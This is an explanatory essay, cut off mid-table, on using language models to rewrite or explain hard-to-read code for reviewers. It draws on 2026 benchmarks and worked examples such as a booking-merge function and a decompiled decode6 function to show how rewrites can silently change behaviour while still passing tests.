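# Using AI models to rewrite or explain hard-to-read correct code so that people can review it

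## What it takes to make correct code reviewable

Code review means having someone other than the author read a change to a program before the team accepts it. Reviewers look for bugs, but Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs's chapter on Google's in-house review tool, *Critique*, says the main goal is a readable and maintainable code base. The author is now often a language model. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) cites a Google figure that AI generated 75% of the company's new code in April 2026, with engineers reviewing and approving the output. Much of this work falls to coding agents, which are language models that can read files, edit them and run commands in a repository (a project's store of code and history). In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), practitioners reported that agents produced code faster than developers could understand it, and that the code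 itself was hard to understand.

*Towards Actionable Visualization* (2026) describes AI output that can be "functionally correct and structurally opaque at once". For the purposes of review, code is opaque when it works but a competent reviewer cannot understand it in the time available. It is reviewable when a competent reviewer can work out what it does and would notice if it were wrong. One remedy for opaque code is to have a strong model rewrite it more plainly or explain it in prose, but the rewrite may behave differently from the original, and the explanation may describe something the code does not do.

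### Why code that passes its tests still needs a reader

A test suite automatically runs code on a fixed set of inputs and checks the results against expected ones, so it covers only the inputs somebody thought of. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues in Python projects. The task was to refactor the way Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The password has to be a string at that point, but the original tests tried only passwords that were already strings, so 25 patches that didn't convert the password to a string passed. Yu and colleagues then used language models to generate stronger tests and ran them on 11,041 patches from the benchmark's thirty leading agents that had passed the old tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. Those agents date from 2025 and newer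 ones may do better, but a test suite still checks only a sample of possible inputs, whoever wrote the code.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that developers write the tests in a pull request (a proposed change submitted for review) to validate that one change, so the tests can reject other valid solutions. Whether tests are too strict or too lenient, they are examples of what somebody wanted, and a reader has to infer the intent behind them.

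The gap is widest in security. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents 450 programming tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The task descriptions covered only functionality, but hidden tests checked both functionality and security. Six frontier agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on 25.1%. For instance, a document importer can handle every ordinary archive correctly and still let a maliciously crafted one write files outside the intended directory.

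A security test would catch a missing check if someone thought to write the test, but a reader can sometimes catch it without one. In *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), the model Kimi-2.6 wrote three programs that reassemble network messages from fragments. All three passed the full public test suite, but 22 of 25 conclusive attacks on them succeeded. The programs sorted the fragments by position and joined them without handling fragments that overlapped, although the protocol note listed the rule on overlaps. Under another setting of the experiment, the same model wrote programs with an explicit overlap check, and only 2 of 27 attacks succeeded. A reader could easily see the difference in the code, but only because the code was simple enough for a missing check to stand out.

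Tests also reveal little about how hard code will be to change later. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had 15 agents repeatedly extend their own programs as the requirements grew. One task starts as a search tool for Python files and later has to support JavaScript, C++, Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds Python-specific logic into the first version can pass the first round of tests but then have to rewrite the program repeatedly. To measure what they call structural erosion, the researchers weighted each function by its number of independent paths times the square root of its line count. They then calculated the share of total weight in functions with more than ten paths. Erosion rose in 77% of runs, and redundant or duplicated code rose in 75.5%. Instructions to write clean code lowered the starting level but didn't slow the decline. These measures describe the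 code's structure, and the experiment didn't test how long a person needed to read it.

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from the research organisation METR, reports how four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the ones that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for their strictness, because they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had in fact merged. Their reasons for rejection included poor style, breaking other code and failing to fix the issue. The agents had no chance to respond to feedback, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the result is better evidence of the limits of tests than of what agents can do today.

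### One function, written twice

The established name for rewriting code without altering what it does is refactoring. Fowler (2004), in *Definition Of Refactoring*, defines it as a change to the internal structure of software that makes it easier to understand and cheaper to modify, and that leaves its observable behaviour alone. A small Python function shows how much the last condition asks. It takes the bookings for a room, each a pair of start and end hours, and merges those that run into each other. Here is a dense version:

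```python
from functools import reduce

def f(r):
    return reduce(lambda o, s: o[:-1] + [(o[-1][0], max(o[-1][1], s[1]))]
                  if o and s[0] <= o[-1][1] else o + [s], sorted(r), [])
```

And a plain one:

```python
def merge_bookings(bookings):
    merged = []
    for start, end in sorted(bookings):
        if merged and start <= merged[-1][1]:
            previous_start, previous_end = merged[-1]
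            merged[-1] = (previous_start, max(previous_end, end))
        else:
            merged.append((start, end))
    return merged
```

Here the dense version is the original and the plain one is the rewrite. Given (9, 11), (10, 12) and (14, 15), both return (9, 12) and (14, 15). A test suite might include that case and a handful of others, but two programs are equivalent only if they give the same observable result on every allowed input. An input on which they behave differently is a divergence. If the model had typed `<` instead of `<=` in the rewrite, the test above would still pass. But the input (9, 10) and (10, 11) would be a divergence, because the original joins the two into (9, 11) and the faulty rewrite would keep them apart.

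The two versions as printed give the same results when each booking is a pair of numbers written as a Python tuple, with round brackets. If a caller writes a booking as a list, [14, 15], the original returns it as a list and the rewrite returns a tuple, and Python treats the two as unequal. If each booking has a third item, such as a name, the original keeps the name on any booking it doesn't merge, while the rewrite stops with an error. The original also copies its whole result at every step, so it is much slower on long inputs.

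Whether a rewrite preserves behaviour depends on who is observing. The Code Whisperer's *What is refactoring?* (2022) lists three readings of "observable behaviour": what one specific observer sees, what all possible observers collectively see, and what reasonable observers see. On the strictest reading almost no edit would qualify as refactoring, so the article defines refactoring more loosely, as a change that "preserves the behavior we care about". That is sensible, but a claim of equivalence is then only as definite as the list of inputs and results it covers, and somebody has to write that list. In a security review, one of the observers is an attacker, who will send inputs no ordinary caller would.

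### What rewriting can remove

No rewrite can remove all of the booking function's difficulty. Someone has to decide whether back-to-back bookings merge, and every correct version has to handle a short booking that falls inside a longer one, which is why the function uses `max`. The slicing, the `lambda` and the one-letter names come from how the function was written, so a rewrite can remove them. Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, called the complexity of the problem essential and the rest accidental. He traced much of the complexity in software to the other systems it has to fit, and wrote that this complexity "cannot be simplified out by any redesign of the software alone".

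Brooks also gave an upper bound on the gains. If accidental difficulty takes up a share *a* of the work, removing all of it speeds the work up by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*), so a tenfold speedup requires *a* to be at least nine-tenths. He was writing about building software, but the arithmetic also applies to reading it. A reviewer who spends thirty minutes on a function, fifteen of them working out the notation, can save at most fifteen minutes. The saving is probably large for a function to which an agent has kept adding branches, and small for a careful implementation of a tax code.

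A rewrite that seems simpler than the problem allows may be wrong. For example, in code that merges overlapping bookings, replacing `max(previous_end, end)` with `end` makes the code shorter and easier to read, but a booking from 9 to 17 that contains another from 10 to 11 then becomes a single booking from 9 to 11. Prose explanations carry the same risk. Brooks warned that descriptions that abstract away a program's complexity often abstract away its essence.

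### Which version runs

A model can rewrite a hard-to-read change for its reviewer by renaming identifiers, breaking up expressions or moving logic into separate functions.

A model can instead reorganise a change without altering the resulting code. Coding agents often deliver tangled patches, which mix edits with different purposes, such as adding a feature and refactoring the code around it. The reviewer then has to work out which edits are meant to change the code's behaviour. The method in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* divides such a patch into a sequence of commits (recorded steps in a project's history), each with a single purpose. The commits stay useful after the review because, as *AtomicCommitBench* (2026) points out, teams rely on both the code and the history that explains it.

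Or the model can describe the code in words, as comments, a summary or answers to the reviewer's questions.

A team that uses a model to rewrite code should first decide which version it will ship. If it ships the rewrite, the reviewer reads the code that will run. If the model wrote `<` instead of `<=` in code that merges bookings, the reviewer can see the `<` and ask whether back-to-back bookings should merge. The review can be sound even if the rewrite and the original differ. Equivalence matters only if the team wants to rely on the original's record, meaning the tests it passed and the time it has run without trouble. Rerunning the test suite on the rewrite easily recovers some of that record. The time in use counts for the rewrite only if the two versions agree on the inputs that users actually send. Code that an agent wrote an hour ago has almost no record to lose, so shipping the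 rewrite is attractive.

Suppose the team ships the original and the reviewer reads the rewrite only as an aid. The team may do this because the original is faster or because other people are editing it. Each conclusion of the review then applies to the shipped code only if the two versions are equivalent in the respect that the conclusion concerns. A fault that the model introduced will raise a false alarm. Worse, the model may silently fix a fault, and the reviewer will then read sound code and approve the broken original. A more capable model is not obviously safer, because it may be better at replacing faulty code with correct code. Even if both versions produce the same outputs, a reviewer who reads only the plain booking function will not learn that the dense one is slow.

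An explanation is faithful if its claims about the code are true. Reviewers can't run an explanation and compare its output with the original's, so they have to check each claim individually. "Merges overlapping bookings" is true of the function above, though it omits that the function also merges back-to-back bookings. "Keeps back-to-back bookings separate" is false, as a single call with (9, 10) and (10, 11) shows. "Joins back-to-back bookings because the room needs no cleaning in between" gives a reason that reviewers can't confirm by reading or running the function, because nothing in it concerns cleaning.

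### What practitioners find opaque

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) that practitioners often say AI-written code comes without reasons of that last sort. The team collected 38,709 public documents on code review, mostly Reddit threads, with several thousand blog posts and articles. They filtered these for relevance, kept the ones from 2025 and 2026, and drew a random sample of 3,100. Three separate instances of a language model labelled the claims in each document and attached a verbatim quotation to every label. One instance was neutral, one was told to look for harm to review, and one was told to look for benefits. From nearly 5,000 labels, the researchers built, largely by hand, a causal theory with 26 factors and 67 relationships between them.

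The key driver in the theory is the volume of code that agents produce. Another is "code opacity (lost intent)": no human formed the intention behind the code, so reviewers have nobody to ask why it was written that way. According to the theory, they work more slowly because they have to reconstruct the intent before they can check the code against it. They also catch less, even when they try hard, because they lack the intent they would use to judge correctness, and they lose motivation. Together with shallow reviewing, opacity adds to "comprehension debt", the code that a team runs but does not understand, which makes the next review harder. Agarwal and colleagues' overall claim is that the outcome depends on the skill of the team's reviewers and how the team organises review, and is not determined by AI.

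Another of their propositions is that polished, idiomatic code makes reviewers less wary, so they look less deeply and miss more. If that is right, a rewrite could make code more pleasant to read without making it more reviewable. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis gives a reason to expect this. Programmers have to understand the code to write a change by hand, but a reviewer can approve an agent's change that has passed the automated tests without understanding it, and people tend to overrate how well they understand how things work. Experiments are needed to find out whether readers of a rewrite catch more.

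Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their material records what people write about review, which may differ from what they do. It over-represents early adopters and companies with tools to sell, and some of the posts may be AI-written. They add that another team might have drawn the factors differently, and they call their theory proposed and untested. Interviews are consistent with it, though. All 33 developers in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) said they generally understand generated code less well than code they wrote themselves, and *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* reports that teams knowingly put off understanding code because it already worked.

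Rewriting code cannot restore a rationale that nobody recorded, and a model's explanation is not a dependable substitute. *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (2026) observes that assistants often explain what their code does but not why it suits the project or what the alternatives were. Whoever requested the booking function is the person to ask about back-to-back bookings.

Agarwal and colleagues also studied what people do in practice, using the histories of 2,860 public repositories. The share of merged agent-written pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. Among projects that merge some changes without human review, 41% of agents' refactorings were merged that way, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. The researchers suggest that projects decide what to review by how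 risky it looks, and a refactoring looks safe only if one assumes that it doesn't change the code's behavior.

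## What models change when asked to make code readable

Suppose three files in a project each contain a copy of the dense booking function, and someone asks an agent to make the code easier to read. The agent has to notice that the function is hard to read and that there are three copies of it. It then has to choose a new structure, such as a single `merge_bookings` in a shared module, change every call to the old copies, delete those copies, and correct any comment or document that mentions them. If the agent stops after writing the shared function, it makes matters worse, because the project now contains four versions and a reader has to find out which one runs.

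Agents do far better at carrying out a restructuring that somebody has described to them than at working out what to restructure.

### Finding something worth changing

*CODETASTE* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) measured the two abilities separately. It used 100 large refactorings that developers had made in 87 open-source repositories, in six programming languages. The average refactoring touched 92 files and about 2,600 lines. The agent starts with the repository from before the refactoring and gets either a detailed description of the change, about 1,900 characters long, or a phrase of about 38 characters that names an area to improve.

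An agent's patch then receives an alignment score:

alignment = (1 if the tests pass, otherwise 0) × (rules satisfied ÷ all rules)

The tests are the repository's own, with some allowance for tests that fail at random. The rules are patterns that a program searches for in the code. A patch satisfies a rule about code the developers removed only if no match remains anywhere, and a rule about code they introduced if there is at least one match. In one JavaScript project, the old pattern is a call to `useStoreSelector`, and the new one is a call to any function whose name starts with `use` and ends in `Store`, so the agent doesn't have to guess the developers' exact names. A language model wrote the rules, and the researchers kept only those that distinguished the developers' version from the one before it. A task has 81 rules on average, 63 of them for removed code.

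| Agent | Detailed instructions | Area only | Area only, plan first | Area only, best of several plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 69.6% | 7.9% | 15.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 34.4% | 7.2% | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.1% | 6.2% | 10.7% | 10.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 30.5% | 7.0% | 3.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 10.7% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.2% |

For the last column, the agent wrote several plans, and a model that had seen the full description of the developers' refactoring picked the plan closest to it. Reviewers won't have such a description in practice, but one who knows the project could choose a plan before the agent edits anything. The gain is clear only for GPT-5.2, and with 100 tasks a difference of a few points means little. All of these models have newer successors.

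GPT-5.2 passed the tests on 87% of the area-only tasks, compared with 76% of the tasks with detailed instructions, so broken code doesn't explain the low scores. It probably passed more often because it changed less. Its average patch was 632 lines when it had only an area to work on and 1,978 lines when it had instructions. In Mockito, a Java testing library, the developers had split one flat package into five and renamed several core classes. When GPT-5.2 was told to "Improve internal organization and naming", it fixed typos in class names and cleaned up some parameter names, but satisfied none of the rules. In the command-line tool for Amazon's cloud, the developers had moved the tests from an outside library to its built-in equivalent. GPT-5.2 left the old import statements in all 178 test files and wrote a small file to make them work.

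*What is the quality of software that AI writes?*, a programmer's account of using later models, reports a similar experience. The programmer once spent half an hour having the agent produce a few hundred lines of code, then four hours getting it to shorten and simplify them. The models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, were weak at finding structural simplifications and tended to add code. But GPT-5.6 on its most expensive setting produced a good design for a hard problem when told to look hard. Like GPT-5.2's gain from planning, this suggests that the models have some of the ability but don't use it when given a short request.

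### Whether the developers' choice is a fair yardstick

A low score on an area-only task means the agent did something different from the developers, but its change could still have been useful. The developers of Bytebase, a database tool, had given the route names in its web interface a consistent pattern. The agents' only instruction was "Refactor routing system". Claude Sonnet 4.5 reorganised the routing code on the server instead, and GPT-5.2 removed an old method from the web interface. Both scored zero, and the benchmark cannot measure whether either change would have helped a reader.

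The score also depends on how clearly the short phrase indicates the expected change. For gqlgen, a Go library, the phrase was "Modernize type declarations across the codebase", which points fairly directly to replacing `interface{}` with the newer `any`. GPT-5.2 made that replacement in 231 files and satisfied every rule.

Some of the rules are arbitrary, which adds noise to the results. Thillen and colleagues had a second model discard rules that enforced an arbitrary choice, and a human expert checked 30 of the rules for new code. The expert considered five of the 19 rules that the model had kept to be arbitrary. On the Amazon tool, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly updated 144 of the 178 test files but satisfied only 15.6% of the rules, partly because it imported the library in the standard way instead of following the project's own convention. The researchers call this scoring a bit harsh.

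Nobody has measured how a second developer would score with the same 38 characters, but I guess the score would be well below 100%.

The benchmark also includes only refactorings that touched at least 45 files, so an agent gets no credit for finding a small, useful simplification. Some of the refactorings, such as the change of testing library, have little to do with readability.

The area-only score is therefore a poor measure of whether agents make code easier to read. The individual patches are better evidence. Correcting typos in Mockito left its flat package as hard to navigate as before, and the workaround in the Amazon tool added another file for readers to understand and removed none of the old imports.

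### Finishing the job

Detailed instructions already specify which changes to make, so the score mostly reflects how completely and safely the agent applies them. GPT-5.2 satisfied 89.0% of the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied 67.0% and passed the tests on only 43% of tasks. Sonnet ran search-and-replace commands across many files, while GPT-5.2 made targeted edits, which cost an average of $5.17 per task compared with $3.46 for Sonnet. Neither agent went far beyond the task. About 48% of the lines GPT-5.2 changed matched a rule, almost the same share as in the developers' own patches.

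*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at what agents leave unfinished. The benchmark includes 70 refactoring tasks written by professional engineers. In one task, the agent has to move the code that deletes a custom domain out of a web controller and into its own function.

Grading starts with the project's existing tests and any hidden tests for the new interface. The agent may not edit test files. A language model then checks the patch against yes-or-no criteria, about 17 per task. For the domain task, these include whether the controller calls the new function and whether the agent removed four imports the controller no longer needs. The agent gets credit only if the patch passes the tests and meets every mandatory criterion.

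On tests alone, every model would have scored between 60% and 80%, but the share of patches that met all the mandatory criteria was roughly 15 to 40 points lower. The leaderboard page for Scale AI's *SWE Atlas* describes the usual failures. Agents move only part of the logic, or create the new module without connecting every caller to it. They also often copy code into a shared module without deleting the original, or leave unused imports behind.

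One task from k6, a load-testing tool, was to add a single new method, `RunSourceData`, and remove the old `SetMain` method and two related fields. Claude Opus 4.7 did this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the new method, which failed a hidden test, and left the old code in place. Someone reading Sonnet's version would have to work out which path the program takes, which the refactoring was supposed to make clear.

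Most models also did poorly at updating documentation, and many left comments that described the old structure. The documentation criteria are optional, so a patch can pass with a comment that is now false. For a reviewer who relies on comments, that may be worse than an unused import. Yet an unused import fails the whole task if it is on the mandatory list, even if the refactoring is mostly good.

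Larger changes are harder for models to complete. Scores fell as the reference solution grew, except for a small rise above 571 lines, where many tasks are mass renames. On a meaningful share of tasks, even the best model missed places that needed editing. Scale AI found that agents tended to pass more often when they searched and read more of the code, which makes sense when the main difficulty is finding every caller.

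*SWE Atlas is Complete* (Siegel, 2026) announced the refactoring leaderboard on 7 May 2026, when Claude Opus 4.7 led with 48.6%. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 led with 54.8%, followed by Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 (46.7%) and GPT-5.5 (44.8%). Each score has a margin of nearly seven points either way, so the order near the top is uncertain. The longer trend is clearer, with Anthropic's Opus models rising on a subset of 30 tasks from under 20% for version 4.1, released in August 2025, to 45% for version 4.7 in April 2026. Newer models may well have surpassed these scores.

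*SWE-Bench ProMax*, a separate benchmark from August 2026, has 170 refactoring tasks in seven languages, with precise descriptions and manually reviewed tests. The best model completed 41.2% of the tasks. The average task involves 11 files and 262 lines, so agents can also struggle on changes much smaller than those in CodeTaste.

### Asking for readability again and again

Reviewers often face a single difficult file. Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) studied refactoring at that scale in *From Restructuring to Stabilization*. They asked GPT-5.1 to refactor each of 230 Java files "for improved readability". The files were 50 to 200 lines long and came from a public collection of algorithms written for teaching. They then repeated the request on the model's output, for five rounds in all, with the model having no memory of earlier rounds.

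The files already followed good practice, but the model left only 45% of lines unchanged in the first round. That share rose to 76%, 86%, 89% and 92% in the next four rounds. The model did most of the restructuring early, renaming things and splitting methods into smaller ones. Over the five rounds, the average file grew from 58 lines of code to 73 and from about three methods to about six, while comments inside the code almost disappeared.

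Losing comments matters for review because a comment may be the only record of why the code was written that way. When asked to pay attention to comments, the model kept more of them, but comments inside the code remained rare.

How much a model keeps changing code over repeated rewrites depends on the prompt. With the general request, changes became small after two or three rounds but never stopped entirely. When the prompt emphasised naming, renames still affected around 20% of lines in later rounds, and some names went back and forth. A new name from the model is therefore weak evidence that the old one was bad.

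Peitek and colleagues also started from damaged versions of the files, one with meaningless names and comments and one with no comments. They conclude that the model steers different versions towards a common form, but their similarity scores support this only in part. Similarity between the original and the version without comments fell from 0.98 to about 0.87, while similarity for the other two pairs rose only slightly, from 0.85 to about 0.87. The versions did become alike in some broad respects, such as the number of methods. The measure also compares only lines that changed, so it may understate how alike whole files became.

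The researchers could run existing unit tests, which check small pieces of a program, for 154 of the files. After they manually excluded failures they considered superficial, 58,419 of 59,489 test results (98.2%) across all versions and rounds were passes. The pass rate fell by less than one percentage point per round. Even the untouched files failed a few tests because of the experimental setup. Because the 98.2% is a share of test results, it doesn't measure how likely a given file is to contain at least one new fault.

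The experiment didn't measure whether anyone found the results easier to read. A first round that alters more than half the lines makes it harder for a reviewer to compare the rewrite with its original. One or two rounds will capture most of what the model can contribute.

### What agents do in real repositories

Agents seldom say that they are improving readability. *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?* (Horikawa, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) searched the messages of about 1.38 million agent commits for words such as "readability" and "clarity", and found them in 0.3%. This probably undercounts readability changes, since a message such as "simplify the parser" would not match. In a sample of 231 of the matching commits to Python code, 42.4% dealt with complex or overlong logic, compared with 18.2% in an earlier study of human developers. Bad names were addressed in 14.3%, compared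 with 20.3% for humans. In one commit, the agent replaced complicated string formatting with a single call to a standard library function.

Results for Java look different at first. In *Agentic Refactoring*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025) used a tool that detects individual refactorings and found 15,451 in 14,998 agent commits, most of them by OpenAI's Codex. Of the refactorings in commits labelled as refactoring, 30.7% changed a variable's type, renamed a parameter or renamed a variable, about twice the human share. Reducing duplication was the main purpose of only 1.1% of these commits, against 13.7% for human refactoring. But the other study sorts whole commits by the problems they address, while *Agentic Refactoring* counts every edit, so a commit that splits one long method and renames ten variables adds mostly renames to its total.

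*How do Agents Refactor* (Ottenhof, Penner and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with developers, using 86 Java projects for each group, and found that agents mostly edited annotations, which are tags attached to code. That result comes largely from Claude Code, which made 16,780 of the 36,196 agent refactorings in just 22 commits. Over 91% of its edits involved annotations. Codex most often renamed parameters, similar to the finding in the larger Java study.

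Agents also mix refactoring with other work. In the larger study, 53.9% of refactorings were in commits whose messages gave no sign of refactoring. The true share is probably higher, because the study's list of signs includes words as general as "add" and "fix". None of these studies shows what the developers had asked for, so an agent may have renamed variables unprompted or because someone told it to.

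### What readability metrics count

Horikawa and colleagues measured 403 of the Python commits before and after the change. Cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through code, rose in 42.7% of them and fell in 9.7%. The Maintainability Index, where a lower value is supposed to mean code that is harder to maintain, fell in 56.1%. The median fall was only 0.12 points, but the mean was 3.25, so a minority of commits lowered it a lot. Some commits also contained unrelated changes, which may account for part of the difference.

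The usual formula for the index is

171 − 5.2 ln *V* − 0.23 *G* − 16.2 ln *L*

where *G* is cyclomatic complexity and *L* is the number of lines. *V*, the Halstead volume, grows with the number of operators and operands in the code and with how many different ones there are. Tools commonly rescale the result to run from 0 to 100, and some add points for comments.

The booking function shows how these numbers can mislead, because its plain version would probably score worse than the dense one on both measures. The plain version has nine lines instead of three, which alone lowers the index by about 18 points before rescaling. If each loop, condition and `and` adds one to a starting value of one, the plain version's complexity is 4 and the dense version's is 3, because the dense version's loop is inside `reduce` and isn't counted.

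The same measures don't reflect whether names are informative or comments are true. Renaming `merge_bookings` to `f` throughout a program doesn't change its volume or its number of paths or lines.

Some of the agents' changes do improve the code. In the Java commits, refactorings that changed both a method's signature and its body, for instance by extracting part of it into a new method, came with a median reduction of 15 lines in class size. Counts of code smells, which are warning signs such as overlong methods or circular dependencies, barely changed. Ottenhof and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between most agents' and developers' refactoring commits in their effect on smells. Cursor's commits added more smells, but the study included only seven Cursor commits.

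Falling metrics are a reason to look at a rewrite, but it takes human readers to find out whether the code is harder to read. Horikawa and colleagues suggest that toolmakers add an agent that monitors measures such as code size and rejects refactorings that make code harder to follow. An agent that relied on line count would reject the plain booking function and accept the renaming to `f`.

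## How readable rewrites change what code does

Peitek and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 rarely broke the small, tidy programs it rewrote. When a rewrite does change what code does, it is often because the model simplified the code by removing a check, variable or conversion that looked redundant but was needed for a minority of inputs.

### Simplifications that are almost right

The third example below is in Java and the others are in Python.

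| What changes | Original | Rewrite | An input that exposes the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| An edge case disappears | `sum(xs) / len(xs) if xs else 0` | `sum(xs) / len(xs)` | For an empty list, the original returns 0 and the rewrite stops with an error |
| Two variables become one | `tax(ship_country)`, `invoice(bill_country)` | `tax(country)`, `invoice(country)` | A customer sends a gift abroad |
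| A reordered calculation overflows | `a / b >= c` | `a >= b * c` | If `a` is 0 and `b` and `c` are 50,000, the product is too big for an `int` and turns negative, so the answer flips to true |
| A type changes | `total // n` | `total / n` | For 6 and 3, the original returns the integer 2 and the rewrite returns 2.0, which cannot index a list |
| A default changes | `30 if t is None else t` | `t or 30` | A caller who sets `t` to 0 gets 30 |

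A test that uses ordinary values can easily miss all of these changes. For example, a test that uses 6 and 3 would miss the type change, because Python treats 2 and 2.0 as equal.

Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026), in *Articulate but Wrong*, measured such changes in a related task. They asked eleven models to port 60 short functions from Python 2 to Python 3 without altering their behaviour. The expression 5/2 gives 2 in Python 2 but 2.5 in Python 3. On functions that depended on such number handling, the models changed the result in 57% of attempts. Another 20 functions needed no porting, but the models changed those anyway in 7.0% of attempts, with two models accounting for most of these changes. The models ranged from Claude 3 Haiku (2024) to GPT-5.1 (late 2025).

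Porting is riskier than tidying because the programming language changes too, so the 7.0% figure is more relevant here. The models changed behaviour more often when the prompt stressed that other code relied on the function (about 32% of attempts) than when it made a direct request (about 19%). Reddy and colleagues suggest that the more emphatic prompt led to more elaborate rewrites. The models also didn't reliably notice their own mistakes, and judged that 83 of the 262 functions whose behaviour had changed still behaved as before.

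A rewrite can also be correct within its own file but break code elsewhere. For instance, a model may change a long method's parameters while splitting it up, so that calls from other files no longer match. Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026), in *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple*, collected 1,455 rewrites of 150 Java files from five model configurations, and their automatic check found at least one broken caller for 7.3% of them. A broader warning flagged 93.8% of the rewrites as high-risk, but it is far too sensitive for its flags to be counted as failures. Of the 65 rewrites with conclusive test results, 60 passed, including 50 that it had flagged. The Java compiler catches most mismatched calls, so these breakages are easier to find than the ones in the table.

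### The decode6 function

The clearest worked example comes from research on decompilers. A compiler turns source code into machine code and discards most of what helps a human reader, including variable names and the layout of data structures. A decompiler works backwards from machine code to something like source code. Security analysts use decompilers to study malware and other programs whose source they don't have.

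Traditional decompilers such as Ghidra and Hex-Rays follow fixed rules and produce C-like code that is hard to read. Where they can't determine something, they leave a visible placeholder, such as the type `undefined4`. Some newer tools pass this output to a language model, which rewrites it as clean C. This step closely resembles rewriting hard-to-read code for a reviewer. Researchers can start with programs whose source they have, then compare the rewrite with the original.

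Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, describe what happened to a C function called `decode6`. It converts a position in a sequence into a column and row of a grid. The sequence fills the grid in vertical bands six columns wide, and the last band takes whatever columns remain. The body of the original looks like this, with more descriptive names:

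```c
long band_width = 6;
long band = index / (height * 6);
long last = (width - 4) / 6;
if (band >= last) {
    band = last;
    band_width = width - last * 6;
}
long rest = index - band * height * 6;
*x = band * 6 + rest % band_width;
*y = height - 1 - rest / band_width;
```

SK2Decompile, a tool that tidies Hex-Rays output with a pair of specially trained models, produced the equivalent of this:

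```c
long r = 6;
long band = index / (height * r);
long last = (width - 4) / r;
if (band >= last) {
    band = last;
    r = width - last * r;
}
*x = (index - band * height * r) % r + band * r;
*y = height - 1 - (index - band * height * r) / r;
```

The original uses 6 for two quantities, and the rewrite stores both in `r`. One is the distance from the start of one band to the start of the next, which never changes. The other is the width of the current band, which changes for the last one. After the rewrite sets `r` to the width of the last band, it also uses `r` to calculate where that band starts, even though the distance between starts is still 6. The rewrite looks like an improvement because it has one fewer variable and names a number that the original repeats five times, which is standard advice for clean code.

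For position 100 in a grid 16 columns wide and 8 rows high, the two versions proceed as follows:

| Step | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Band containing position 100 | 100 / 48 = 2 | 100 / 48 = 2 |
| Number of the last band | 12 / 6 = 2 | 12 / 6 = 2 |
| Width of the last band | 16 − 12 = 4 | 16 − 12 = 4, which replaces the 6 in `r` |
| Positions in earlier bands | 2 × 8 × 6 = 96 | 2 × 8 × 4 = 64 |
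| Positions into this band | 100 − 96 = 4 | 100 − 64 = 36 |
| Column | 12 + 0 = 12 | 8 + 0 = 8 |
| Row | 7 − 1 = 6 | 7 − 9 = −2 |

The original gives (12, 6), but the rewrite gives (8, −2), and row −2 doesn't exist. The two versions agree for every position before the last band, and they agree everywhere if the last band is six columns wide.

The rewrite passed all ten of the benchmark's tests for `decode6` because none of them reaches the last band. On 100 automatically generated inputs, it matched the original on only 70. The raw Hex-Rays output matched on all 100, so the rewrite introduced the fault.

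A second tool, LLM4Decompile, made a different mistake in the same function. It kept the two uses of 6 separate, but where the original compares band numbers to test for the last band, it checks whether `index >= last * height * 6`. The two tests always give the same result if integers have no size limit. But in a grid ten billion columns wide and a billion rows high, the product is too large for a 64-bit integer and turns negative, so position 0 ends up in the last band. This version also passed the ten tests, and it matched the original on 66 of the 100 generated inputs.

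No ordinary caller would ask for a grid of that size, so a team could reasonably disallow it. The merged variable is harder to justify because it causes errors even on a 16 by 8 grid.

### What happened to the other functions

Liu and colleagues applied the same kind of comparison to eight tools, in nine configurations, using 3,089 C functions. Of these, 2,511 came from four existing benchmarks, 291 came from libraries on GitHub, and the other 287 contained publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. For each function, a fuzzer ran the original and collected inputs that reached as much of its code as possible. The researchers then ran each tool's version on the same inputs and compared return values, memory written, global variables, crashes and hangs.

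Of the rewrites that passed every test supplied with the benchmarks, 4.9% still behaved differently from the original code. Over three-quarters of those returned a wrong result without crashing.

Results were worse for the library functions, which had no supplied tests. The table gives percentages of all functions in each group. A rewrite "matches" if it agreed with the original on every generated input.

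| Tool | Library functions: build | match | diverge | Vulnerable functions: build | match | diverge | lose the crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 75 | 74 | 1 | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| LLM4Decompile, from Ghidra | 90 | 62 | 28 | 64 | 38 | 17 | 9 |
| DeGPT with Qwen3.6, from Ghidra | 74 | 69 | 5 | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| Hex-Rays | 81 | 78 | 3 | 23 | 19 | 3 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2, from Hex-Rays | 80 | 71 | 9 | 31 | 25 | 3 | 3 |
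| SK2Decompile, from Hex-Rays | 41 | 32 | 9 | 11 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

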